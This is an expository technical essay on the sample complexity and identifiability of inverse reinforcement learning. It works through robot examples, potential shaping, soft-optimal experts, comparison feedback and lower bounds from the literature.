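# The sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning and the cost of recovering a reward function

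## Rewards, demonstrations, comparisons and what counts as recovery

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an expert assumed to pursue it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for the inverse problem. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. Related methods use comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two courses of behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, treated both demonstrations and comparisons as feedback from which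 a system can learn a reward before training on it.

The sample complexity of a method for inferring a reward function is the number of samples it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. This number depends on the dimension of the space of candidate rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the established bounds are polynomial in the dimension, so the claim that sample complexity grows exponentially with dimension needs qualification. Much of the confusion arises because "dimension", "sample" and "recovery" each have several meanings in this literature, and a bound that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

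### A delivery robot

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. For example, suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building of 500 floor tiles. Its state is the tile it stands on and whether it still holds the parcel, which makes 1,000 states. Its actions are moves to neighbouring tiles, and the transition probabilities give the chance that a move ends on each tile. In the grid that Abbeel and Ng (2004) used to test their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the delivery robot's moves always succeed.

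A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. To keep this sum finite, we can either stop after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, or multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The robot has a fixed horizon and no discount.

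Its reward is linear, a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The features take the value 1 when the robot is on carpet, when it is among people, and when it hands over the parcel, and 0 otherwise. The true weights, which only the expert acts on, are w* = (−0.1, −0.3, 0.6). For a linear reward one can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards. The sums have a name, the feature expectations of a policy π:

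μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], and therefore expected return = w · μ(π),

where φ(s) is the vector of features in state s and E is the average over whatever chance enters the trajectory. Suppose the robot can follow only three courses.

| Course | Steps on carpet | Steps among people | Deliveries | Return under w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Through the crowded hall | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
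| Staying at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert, say a technician who steers the robot by hand, goes over the carpet.

### What a demonstration and a comparison reveal

If the technician is optimal, the demonstration rules out every weight vector under which another course would have earned more. The carpet route must earn at least as much as the crowded hall, so 4w₁ ≥ 2w₂, and at least as much as staying at the start, so 4w₁ + w₃ ≥ 0. If the technician merely says that they prefer the carpet route to the crowded hall, we learn only the first condition, because both routes deliver the parcel and the delivery weight w₃ cancels.

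*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this geometrically. For linear rewards, a comparison cuts the space of candidate rewards in two with a hyperplane and discards one side. A demonstration is also a choice, but from all the trajectories the expert could have produced, so it makes many cuts at once and leaves fewer candidates. But nobody writes down this larger set of options. If the learner assumes the technician could have taken a route that was locked, it will draw a false conclusion about why the technician avoided it.

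People also answer inconsistently. The usual description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in return:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

with G₁ and G₂ the two returns and β a measure of how reliably the person picks the better one. The carpet route beats the crowded hall by 0.2. At β = 1 the technician picks it only 55% of the time, and one would have to collect roughly 270 independent answers to the same question before the majority was right with 95% probability. At β = 10 the figure is 88%, and three answers will do. A count of comparisons therefore means little without the noise level and the scale of the returns.

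Demonstrations can also be noisy. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of action), so better actions are more likely but not certain. An expert who follows such a policy makes mistakes, and how often they occur gives information about how much reward they lose.

### What counts as one sample

Collecting an expert trajectory takes considerable effort because someone competent has to perform the whole task, but a 50-step trajectory shows 50 of the expert's actions. An answered comparison provides at most one bit of information. Comparisons may still be the easier way to recover a reward. Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, which will not hold for every task.

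The learner can also query a simulator, which the literature calls a generative model. The learner names a state and an action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the transition probabilities. This answer contains nothing about the reward, but it is useful because one cannot tell whether the expert's action was the best available without knowing where the other actions lead.

Papers combine these in different ways. Abbeel and Ng count expert trajectories and take the transition probabilities as given. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023), one query returns both a next state and the expert's action in the queried state. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) counts transition samples and expert samples separately. Letting the learner query the expert in any state is a strong assumption,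 since a recorded demonstration shows only the states the expert visited.

### Which dimension

The delivery robot's reward has three unknown weights, so its dimension d is 3. Without features, the reward would be a table with a separate entry for each of the 1,000 states. Such a table is a linear reward with one feature per state, so d would equal the number of states S, or S times the number of actions if the reward also depends on the action. A bound polynomial in d can therefore still be too large to be useful when the environment has many states.

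A reward of free shape can be any reasonably smooth function of some input, rather than a short list of weights or a table. The relevant size is then the input dimension p, the number of coordinates that describe a state, action or trajectory. If the robot's reward were an unknown function of a 64 by 64 greyscale camera image, p would be 4,096. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* takes this approach. It models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and learns the reward's values at a set of reference points, which have to cover the relevant part of the input space well.

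These numbers can differ widely within one problem, as Abbeel and Ng's grid shows. It has 128 by 128 cells, so S = 16,384. Each of its 64 blocks has one feature, so d = 64. A cell's position takes two coordinates, so p = 2. In a second version, Abbeel and Ng told the algorithm which blocks had non-zero reward, which reduced d to about six on average for the same grid. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it as an advantage of such methods that their sample complexity depends on the number of features and not on the size of the state space. They are right, but choosing the features takes prior knowledge of the problem that the algorithm would otherwise have to learn, and this is a good part of the learning.

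In the linear MDPs that Lazzati and colleagues study, d is the number of features that describe both the transition probabilities and the reward. This is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward alone, so a bound proved under it does not necessarily hold when only the reward is linear.

### Three standards of success

The most literal standard is that the estimated weights ŵ lie within some distance ε of w*. This only makes sense once the scale of the weights is fixed, because doubling them all doesn't change which course is best.

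However, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so some researchers estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. They measure the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between corresponding entries in the two reward tables.

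The remaining standard applies to the learner's behaviour rather than the reward it recovers. The learner should produce a policy whose return, under the true and still unknown reward, is at most ε below the expert's. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning the reward for its own sake, as when eliciting a person's preferences, from learning it only as a means to a good policy.

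In the delivery robot example, a learner can meet the behavioural standard with the wrong reward. Suppose it sees the technician's route and returns the weights ŵ = (0.1, −0.3, 0.6). Under these weights the carpet route has a return of 1.0 and the other two courses have a return of 0, so the robot goes over the carpet as the technician does and gets the same true return, 0.2. The policy is perfect, but the carpet weight has the wrong sign, so the learner has inferred a reward for wearing out the carpet. More demonstrations of the same route would not correct the mistake, though it would show up in a building with a route over bare floor.

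Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on this slack. Suppose that a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for any weight vector of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for every such w, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true w. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the same step as a practical reformulation of IRL, in which matching the expert's features replaces the search for the true weights.

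Conversely, accurate weights give a good policy. Let π* be optimal for w* and π̂ optimal for ŵ. The loss from using π̂ is w* · (μ(π*) − μ(π̂)). Replacing w* with ŵ in this expression gives at most zero, because π̂ is optimal for ŵ. The loss is therefore at most ‖w* − ŵ‖ times ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖. Metelli and colleagues have a similar result for feasible sets. If the estimated set is within ε of the true one, then for every feasible reward the estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies lose at most an amount proportional to Hε. Good behaviour is therefore the weakest of the three requirements, and it should need the fewest samples.

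### Reading a bound

A random sample can always be unrepresentative, so guarantees allow for some error, ε, and some probability of failure, δ. A typical guarantee is that, with a specified number of samples, the method's answer is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call a method that satisfies this guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC.

An upper bound is a number of samples with which a stated method provably succeeds. For example, Abbeel and Ng proved that, for fixed ε, δ and γ, a number of expert trajectories proportional to d log d is enough to obtain a policy within ε of the expert's return. Another method might need fewer trajectories. A lower bound is a number of samples below which every method, known or not yet invented, fails on some problem in the class. That problem may be unusual, and practical cases may be easier.

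Lazzati and colleagues give a short proof that S queries to the expert are necessary, where S is the number of states, even when the reward has only one weight (d = 1). Each problem in the proof lasts one step and has S possible starting states and two actions. The first action has reward θ, which lies between −1 and 1, and the second has reward 0. If the expert takes the first action in every state, every θ from 0 to 1 makes the expert optimal. If the expert takes the second action in exactly one state, only θ = 0 does. The Hausdorff distance between these two feasible sets is 1. A method that queries the expert in fewer than S states can miss the exceptional state, and it then can't tell which set is the true one.

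The large sample requirement here comes from the criterion. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and θ = 1, the expert with one exceptional state earns only 0.001 less than the best possible return. That difference is negligible, but the exceptional state removes every reward except zero from the feasible set. For this reason, Lazzati and colleagues abandon the feasible set for large state spaces and score each candidate reward by how far the expert's return under it falls below the best possible.

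Ignoring constants, the three growth rates that come up most often in discussions of dimension compare as follows.

| | Linear, d | Quadratic, d² | Exponential, 2ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| d = 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At one answered comparison per second and d = 100, a method that needs d comparisons takes under two minutes, one that needs d² takes under three hours, and one that needs 2ᵈ takes about 4 × 10²² years. At d = 10 all three are practical, and the slowest takes 17 minutes. Constants can easily reverse the order at d = 10, where a method that needs 1,000d comparisons takes longer than one that needs 2ᵈ. Experiments with a handful of features are therefore weak evidence of how a method's sample requirement grows with the number of features.

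## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

More samples reduce some of the error in IRL, but they do not resolve the ambiguity between rewards that explain the same behaviour. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would determine the reward, and up to which transformations. To separate this question from sampling error, we assume the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's policy exactly.

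### The inequalities for an optimal expert

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Take a reward that depends only on the state, so that it is a vector R with S entries, and number the actions in each state so that the expert always takes a₁. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let V be the vector of expected returns that the expert collects from each state. The expert receives the reward of the current state and then the discounted value of the next one, so

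V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

By Bellman's optimality condition, a policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, earns more. Taking action a once is worth R + γP_aV, so the expert is optimal if R + γP₁V ≥ R + γP_aV in every state. R cancels, and substituting for V gives

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

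Oh sets out the same steps in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With A actions there are S(A − 1) of these inequalities, all linear in R. The zero reward satisfies all of them because both sides are then 0. Any constant reward also satisfies them, because V is then equal in all states and where an action leads makes no difference. If two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and all their positive multiples, which makes the feasible reward set a cone.

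Normalising the reward does not remove every trivial solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the entries of the reward table to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a table whose entries are all equal, which makes every policy optimal.

### Two rooms and two weights

Suppose a robot is either in a hall or at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. Moving in either direction gives a reward of m, staying at the dock gives c, and staying in the hall gives 0. The reward is therefore linear in m and c, with d = 2. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert moves to the dock and stays there.

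This reward also depends on the action, so it no longer cancels, but we can still test single deviations. The expert's return is 10c from the dock and m + 9c from the hall. Waiting one step in the hall first would return 0.9(m + 9c), which is an improvement unless m + 9c ≥ 0. Leaving the dock once and coming back would return 1.9m + 8.1c, which is more than 10c unless c ≥ m. If we plot m horizontally and c vertically, the feasible rewards fill the wedge between the rays through (1, 1) and (−9, 1), about 36% of all directions.

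| m | c | Feasible | Best course under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | yes | Go to the dock and stay |
| 0.5 | 1 | yes | Go to the dock and stay |
| 0 | 0 | yes | Anything |
| −10 | 1 | no | Never leave the hall |
| 2 | 1 | no | Move back and forth for ever |

The first reward penalises moving and the second rewards it, but both produce the same behaviour while the dock is there. If someone removes the dock and leaves two ordinary rooms, a robot with the first reward stands still, while a robot with the second never stops moving.

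Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest using a linear programme to find the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. In the example, the expert's action beats the alternative by 0.1m + 0.9c in the hall and by 1.9(c − m) at the dock. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the sum of these margins is largest at (−1, 1). The heuristic returns this answer even when the true reward is (0.5, 1), because the expert behaves identically under both rewards.

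For a full reward table, we can write down everything the inequalities leave open. Choose any value V(s) for each state, and choose a non-negative gap for each action the expert avoids. Then

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − gap(s, a)

is a feasible reward, with the gap equal to 0 for the expert's own action, and every feasible reward has this form. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version for finite horizons. There are S values and S(A − 1) gaps to choose, which makes SA free numbers, as many as the table has entries. Observing an optimal expert therefore cuts away part of the space of candidates without reducing its dimension at all.

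### Potential shaping

The free values V in this formula correspond to a well-known way of changing a reward. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards along a trajectory, the potential of each state after the first is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, is left. All trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. This change to the reward is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no other additive change preserves the optimal policies under all possible transition probabilities (recounted in Skalse, 2025, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

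For example, if m = 0 and c = 1, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays at the dock. Adding a potential of 10 at the dock and 0 in the hall changes the rewards to 9 for arriving at the dock, 0 for staying there and −10 for leaving. The best policy is still to go to the dock and stay.

Such a substitution can be harmful in a new environment, depending on how the learner stores the reward. Suppose someone locks the door while the robot is in the hall. Under the original reward, all the robot's actions are now equally good. The same is true under the shaped reward if it gives 9 only when the robot actually arrives. But if the learner stored the reward as a table of states and actions, the entry for moving out of the hall is 9, so the robot receives 9 for every failed attempt and will keep pushing against the locked door forever.

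### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much the mistakes of a soft-optimal expert reveal. Let λ be the weight of the entropy bonus, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. The soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ).

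An action that the expert chooses half as often as the best one is therefore worse by exactly λ log 2. The gaps, of which an optimal expert shows only the sign, are now known numbers. Taking logarithms and writing Q as immediate reward plus discounted future value gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of the function v gives a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. They insert this reward into the soft-optimality equation and compare the true value function with v. Discounting would shrink the largest and smallest differences towards zero, so the equation can hold only if the difference is zero everywhere. Since v is arbitrary, S numbers remain unknown. For the office building with 1,000 states and, say, four actions, the policy fixes 3,000 of the 4,000 entries in the reward table and leaves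 1,000 free.

One choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π. This reward only restates the policy, and an expert who pursued it would have no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a similarly short-sighted expert.

These counts apply to a full table. With few features, the remaining freedom can disappear, because a shaped reward may not be a weighted sum of the features. In the two-room example, staying in the hall must be worth 0, so the hall's potential must be 0. Both directions of travel must be worth the same, so the dock's potential must also be 0. A soft-optimal expert's policy therefore determines m and c completely. If λ = 1 and the expert stays at the dock in 90% of the steps it begins there, the weights are m ≈ 1.16 and c ≈ 2.31 when it leaves the hall 90% of the time, and m ≈ −0.44 and c ≈ 0.91 when it leaves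 only 60% of the time. An optimal expert would behave identically under both sets of weights. If the true reward contains something that the two features can't express, the learner will still solve for m and c, but the answer will be wrong. Recovering the weights also requires knowing λ, because doubling λ and the reward together leaves the policy unchanged.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result from entropy to other strongly convex bonuses for spreading probability over actions. The result does not extend to an expert who takes the best action most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise, because how often such an expert makes a mistake is unrelated to how bad the mistake is.

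Even more reward functions explain the same behaviour if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any redistribution among next states that keeps the average the same. For example, if a move succeeds 70% of the time, we can add 3 to the reward for success and subtract 7 from the reward for failure without changing the average. In an environment where moves succeed 90% of the time, the same change adds 2 to the average. Skalse and colleagues prove that such redistribution can give the expected reward any value for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This doesn't matter to a learner that only has to behave well in the original environment,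 but the learned reward isn't guaranteed to transfer to another environment unless we assume from the start that the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

### Comparisons with and without noise

For comparisons, Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, whose errors they call Boltzmann noise. They first let people compare fragments of trajectories of any length. With unlimited answers the learner knows the probability P that a person prefers the first fragment, and inverting the model gives the difference in return:

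G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) ).

An empty fragment has a return of 0, so comparing it with a single step gives the reward for that step. If β is known, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, with no shaping term or constant left over. This result depends largely on the very short fragments. If people compare only whole trajectories that begin in a starting state, potential shaping again has no effect on the comparisons, as long as all starting states have the same potential.

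A person who never makes mistakes provides less information. Without mistakes, the technician comparing two routes for the delivery robot always prefers the better one, whether its return is higher by 0.2 or by 200. These answers are ordinal because they give the order of the returns but not the distances between them. With noise at β = 1, the technician prefers the better route 55% of the time when the difference is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2. The answers are then cardinal, because the frequency of mistakes measures the size of the difference.

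The distances between returns matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 10, 9 and 0, and the robot can choose between the middle one for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5, so the robot should decline it. If the returns are 10, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the robot should accept. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are therefore not always enough to compute an optimal policy, even in the environment where people made them. One remedy is to ask people to compare gambles. Even without noise, consistent answers to all such questions determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

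The argument requires unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form, so it does not show that unreliable people are better teachers. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise do not reveal distances. If β times the difference in return is 10, the model predicts about one mistake in 22,000 answers, so in practice the learner would see none and would learn only the order.

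### An expert of unknown rationality

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's skill, biases and errors. The learner observes the policy and has to find both the planner and the reward.

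Without restrictions on the planner, the observed policy doesn't rule out any reward function, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Whatever policy the learner then adopts, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

Results of this type are common in learning theory, and the usual answer is to prefer simple explanations. The main contribution of the paper is to show that this doesn't help here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. They construct three explanations of any policy π:

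- a planner that always outputs π, together with the zero reward;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward.

A short program can construct each of these from π. Every explanation of π has to contain the information in π, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also turns any explanation into its opposite, and adds almost nothing to the length. For example, the delivery robot's technician may be a competent person who wants parcels delivered, or a perfectly incompetent one who wants to stop them from arriving and always fails.

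Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, based on qualitative evidence, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than these three. A reasonable explanation has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even within one person over time. The formal part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, since any explanation can be the shortest in a contrived language. The argument about reversed signs needs the fewest assumptions, and I think it is the most damaging to the hope that simplicity alone will suffice.

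By assuming that people pursue their goals with better-than-random success, the learner could reject the first and third explanations but not the second. An expert who is rewarded for doing what π does is perfectly rational in following π, so that reward also belongs to the feasible set of an optimal expert.

### Ways of living with the ambiguity

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot come from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. The common models of optimal and soft-optimal experts are assumptions of this kind. Skalse's thesis describes work on more realistic models, including those of experts who discount the future hyperbolically or are sensitive to risk. It also reports experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong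 model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. The planner can in principle be learned from separate data, but Shah and colleagues had considerable practical difficulty doing this. Skalse thinks no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so researchers need to know how much error a method can tolerate.

Given a model of rationality, a learner can narrow down the reward by observing the same expert under different conditions. In the two-room example, suppose the expert becomes less patient and the discount factor falls to 0.5. The expert now stays where it starts, whether in the hall or at the dock. This implies m + c ≤ 0, which combines with the earlier inequalities to give −9c ≤ m ≤ −c. The wedge shrinks from 36% of all directions to 11%, and we now know that the reward for moving is negative.

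Cao and colleagues prove that observing a soft-optimal expert under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities can be enough to determine the whole reward table up to a constant. Each condition expresses the reward in terms of its own unknown value function. Equating the two expressions gives SA linear equations in 2S unknowns, which have a unique solution, up to constants, if the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough in their effects. If they barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. A known deadline can have a similar effect within a single environment, because at the last step the expert considers only the immediate reward and a known final payoff. For optimal experts, Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who need several suitably chosen environments to recover a reward on states up to scale and a constant.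 Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a sequence of tasks where the person gives a demonstration only after the learner acts suboptimally.

Observing the expert in a second environment does not show how rational the expert is. A planner that minimises the negated reward explains the expert's behaviour equally well in both environments. Researchers can often change the environment, but it is hard to find the same person with two different discount factors.

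Where more observations are unavailable, the learner can still choose its actions with the whole feasible set in mind. Most existing methods pick one feasible reward and optimise it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose whatever has the smallest loss under the least favourable feasible reward:

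minimise over x the maximum over r in the feasible set of Loss(r, x).

Here x can be a policy, a reward or an answer to a question about the expert's preferences. This minimum measures how badly the available feedback suits the task. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback.

We can compute the robust policy for the robot whose dock has been removed. Setting c = 1 fixes the scale, and the original demonstration then leaves m anywhere between −9 and 1. A robot that moves with probability q at each step has a return of 10qm. Compared with the best policy, it loses 10(1 − q) if m = 1 and 90q if m = −9. The larger of these losses is smallest at q = 0.1, where both equal 9. The robust policy therefore moves with probability 0.1 at each step and guarantees a loss of at most 9, only slightly better than the loss of 10 that the robot risks by standing still. Lazzati and Metelli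 acknowledge that some problems have no acceptable robust solution, in which case one must collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

The second observation, at the lower discount factor, narrows m to between −9 and −1. Standing still is now optimal under every candidate and the uninformativeness is 0, although the possible values of m still span a factor of nine.

Planning for the worst case can also give too much weight to an unlikely reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the average, or centroid, of a set of candidate rewards. If all values of m from −9 to 1 are equally likely, the average is −4 and the robot should stand still, with an expected loss of only 0.5. But treating the values as equally likely is an assumption about the reward, and Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case to avoid making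 one.

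## Bounds when every state has its own reward

With a finite number of states, a learner can give every state its own reward value and make no assumption about features. The reward is then a table, and its dimension d is S or SA, or SAH if the reward can change at each of the H steps. The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from samples, and errors in these estimates carry over to the set of rewards that seem to explain the behaviour. The bounds below are all polynomial in S and A, though S can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of state variables.

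### One reward that makes the expert optimal

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) look for a single state-based reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The learner is given the expert's policy and estimates the transition probabilities from trajectories. Each of the S(A − 1) optimality inequalities has the form F · R ≥ 0, where the vector F depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A reward is feasible if all these vectors lie on one side of the hyperplane perpendicular to it.

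Whether such a reward exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the vectors. If the origin is inside the hull, only the zero reward works, and if it is outside, infinitely many rewards do. If it is on the boundary, non-zero rewards exist, but under each of them the expert's action ties with another action in at least one state. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can then put the origin inside the estimated hull, so no finite number of samples is enough.

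Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume a margin β. Some reward R*, whose entries have absolute values that sum to 1, must satisfy every inequality with at least β to spare. Among all rewards with F̂ · R ≥ 1 for every estimated vector F̂, their method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within e of the true value. Then R*/(β − e) meets the estimated constraints, so the absolute values of the chosen reward R̂ sum to at most 1/(β − e), and

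F · R̂ ≥ 1 − e/(β − e).

The right-hand side is at least 0 when e ≤ β/2. The learner reaches this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (64 / (αβ²)) · (((S − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² · log(4SA/δ),

where every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order n² log(nk) for n states and k actions, or S² log(SA) in our notation. The summary treats α and β as constants. But the probabilities of reaching the S states sum to 1, so α is at most 1/S and the bound grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA).

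For 7 states, 7 actions, γ = 0.1, β = 0.0032 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at least 1.4 billion samples. In simulations on 30 random environments of this size, the method found a correct reward in almost every trial with on the order of S² log(SA)/β² samples, which is about 19 million before constants. Ng and Russell's linear programme did much worse on the same data.

### A family of problems that are hard to tell apart

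In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) also study the minimum number of samples that any method needs. They construct a family of problems in which a correct reward for one problem is wrong for all the others. A learner that returns a correct reward has therefore identified the problem, so it needs enough data to tell the problems apart.

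In every problem of the family, the expert's action leads from any state to each of the S states with probability 1/S. The only other action has transition probabilities that differ slightly from 1/S, and the problems differ only in these probabilities. For each state, the S differences from 1/S sum to zero, so they form a vector in an (S − 1)-dimensional space.

Komanduru and Honorio choose the problems using a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere with at least some angle θ between any two. Joining neighbouring points gives a polyhedron, and each of its faces spans a cone from the centre of the sphere. For each face, they can choose the second action so that, after a change of coordinates, the feasible rewards fill exactly that cone. The cones meet only at their boundaries, so a reward pointing at the middle of one face is correct for only one problem. With four states, the sphere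 is an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. Twelve points on it can form an icosahedron, whose 20 faces give 20 problems. For a fixed θ below 90°, the number of problems grows exponentially with S.

Next, the proof shows that these problems produce similar trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions measures how strongly, on average, an observation from one of them favours it over the other. If the vectors of differences have length ρ, the divergence between m-step trajectories from any two of the problems is at most

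(m − 1) · 2ρ²S / (1 − Sρ).

With ρ = 1/√(2S(S − 1)), this is about 3.4/S per step when S is large, so each step provides less evidence as the number of states increases.

Fano's inequality turns these two facts into a sample requirement. If one of M equally likely problems generates the data, and the data carry an amount of information I about which one it is, then any guess is wrong with probability at least

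1 − (I + log 2) / log M.

The largest divergence between any two of the problems bounds I from above. To be right more than half the time, the learner needs more than ½ log M − log 2 of information, and it gains at most about 3.4/S per step. It therefore needs on the order of S log M steps.

For their main result, Komanduru and Honorio use the spherical code with the fewest possible points, which gives M = S problems and a lower bound of order S log S (n log n in their notation). With 100 states, any method is wrong at least half the time after 47 steps. These steps all come from a single trajectory, although Metelli and colleagues cite the result as a number of trajectories.

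Larger families don't raise the requirement by much. At θ = 60° and S = 100, the theorem allows more than a billion problems, but the requirement rises only from 47 steps to about 280, because the bound from Fano's inequality depends on the logarithm of the number of problems. The larger family also has a margin β about 100 times smaller. An exponential number of candidate rewards therefore doesn't by itself make the sample complexity exponential.

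For the family with M = S problems, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger than the factor of about S that separates S² log(SA) from S log S. The upper bound also depends on α and β. In this family, α is 1/S and β shrinks in proportion to S to the power −3/2, so the upper bound grows like S⁶ log S. The two results don't determine where the family's true sample complexity lies between S log S and S⁶ log S.

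Komanduru and Honorio also tested five methods in simulation, including their own, Ng and Russell's, Bayesian IRL and the Gaussian process method. For 7 states, 7 actions and β = 0.0032, the version of the lower bound that keeps β explicit gives about 370 samples. Each method succeeded in less than half of the trials when the sample size was near or below this number, and improved only when it was well above. This is consistent with the bound, but a test with seven states is too small to show how the required number of samples grows.

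By this standard of success, IRL is harder than learning a near-optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary learner that confuses two almost equally good actions loses almost no reward. Here the expert's action has to come out best in every state, so near-ties take many samples to resolve. This difficulty comes from requiring exact optimality, and an ordinary learner would face it too if it had to find the exactly optimal policy.

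### Estimating every feasible reward at once

Metelli and colleagues set a more ambitious target, the whole feasible reward set. The estimated set must lie within Hausdorff distance ε of the true one, and the learner can query a simulator for any state, action and step. The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and can change from step to step, so d = SAH. They prove that every method needs a number of queries of order

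H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε².

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the bound contains H² instead of H³. For fixed H and A, the bound grows quadratically with the number of table entries.

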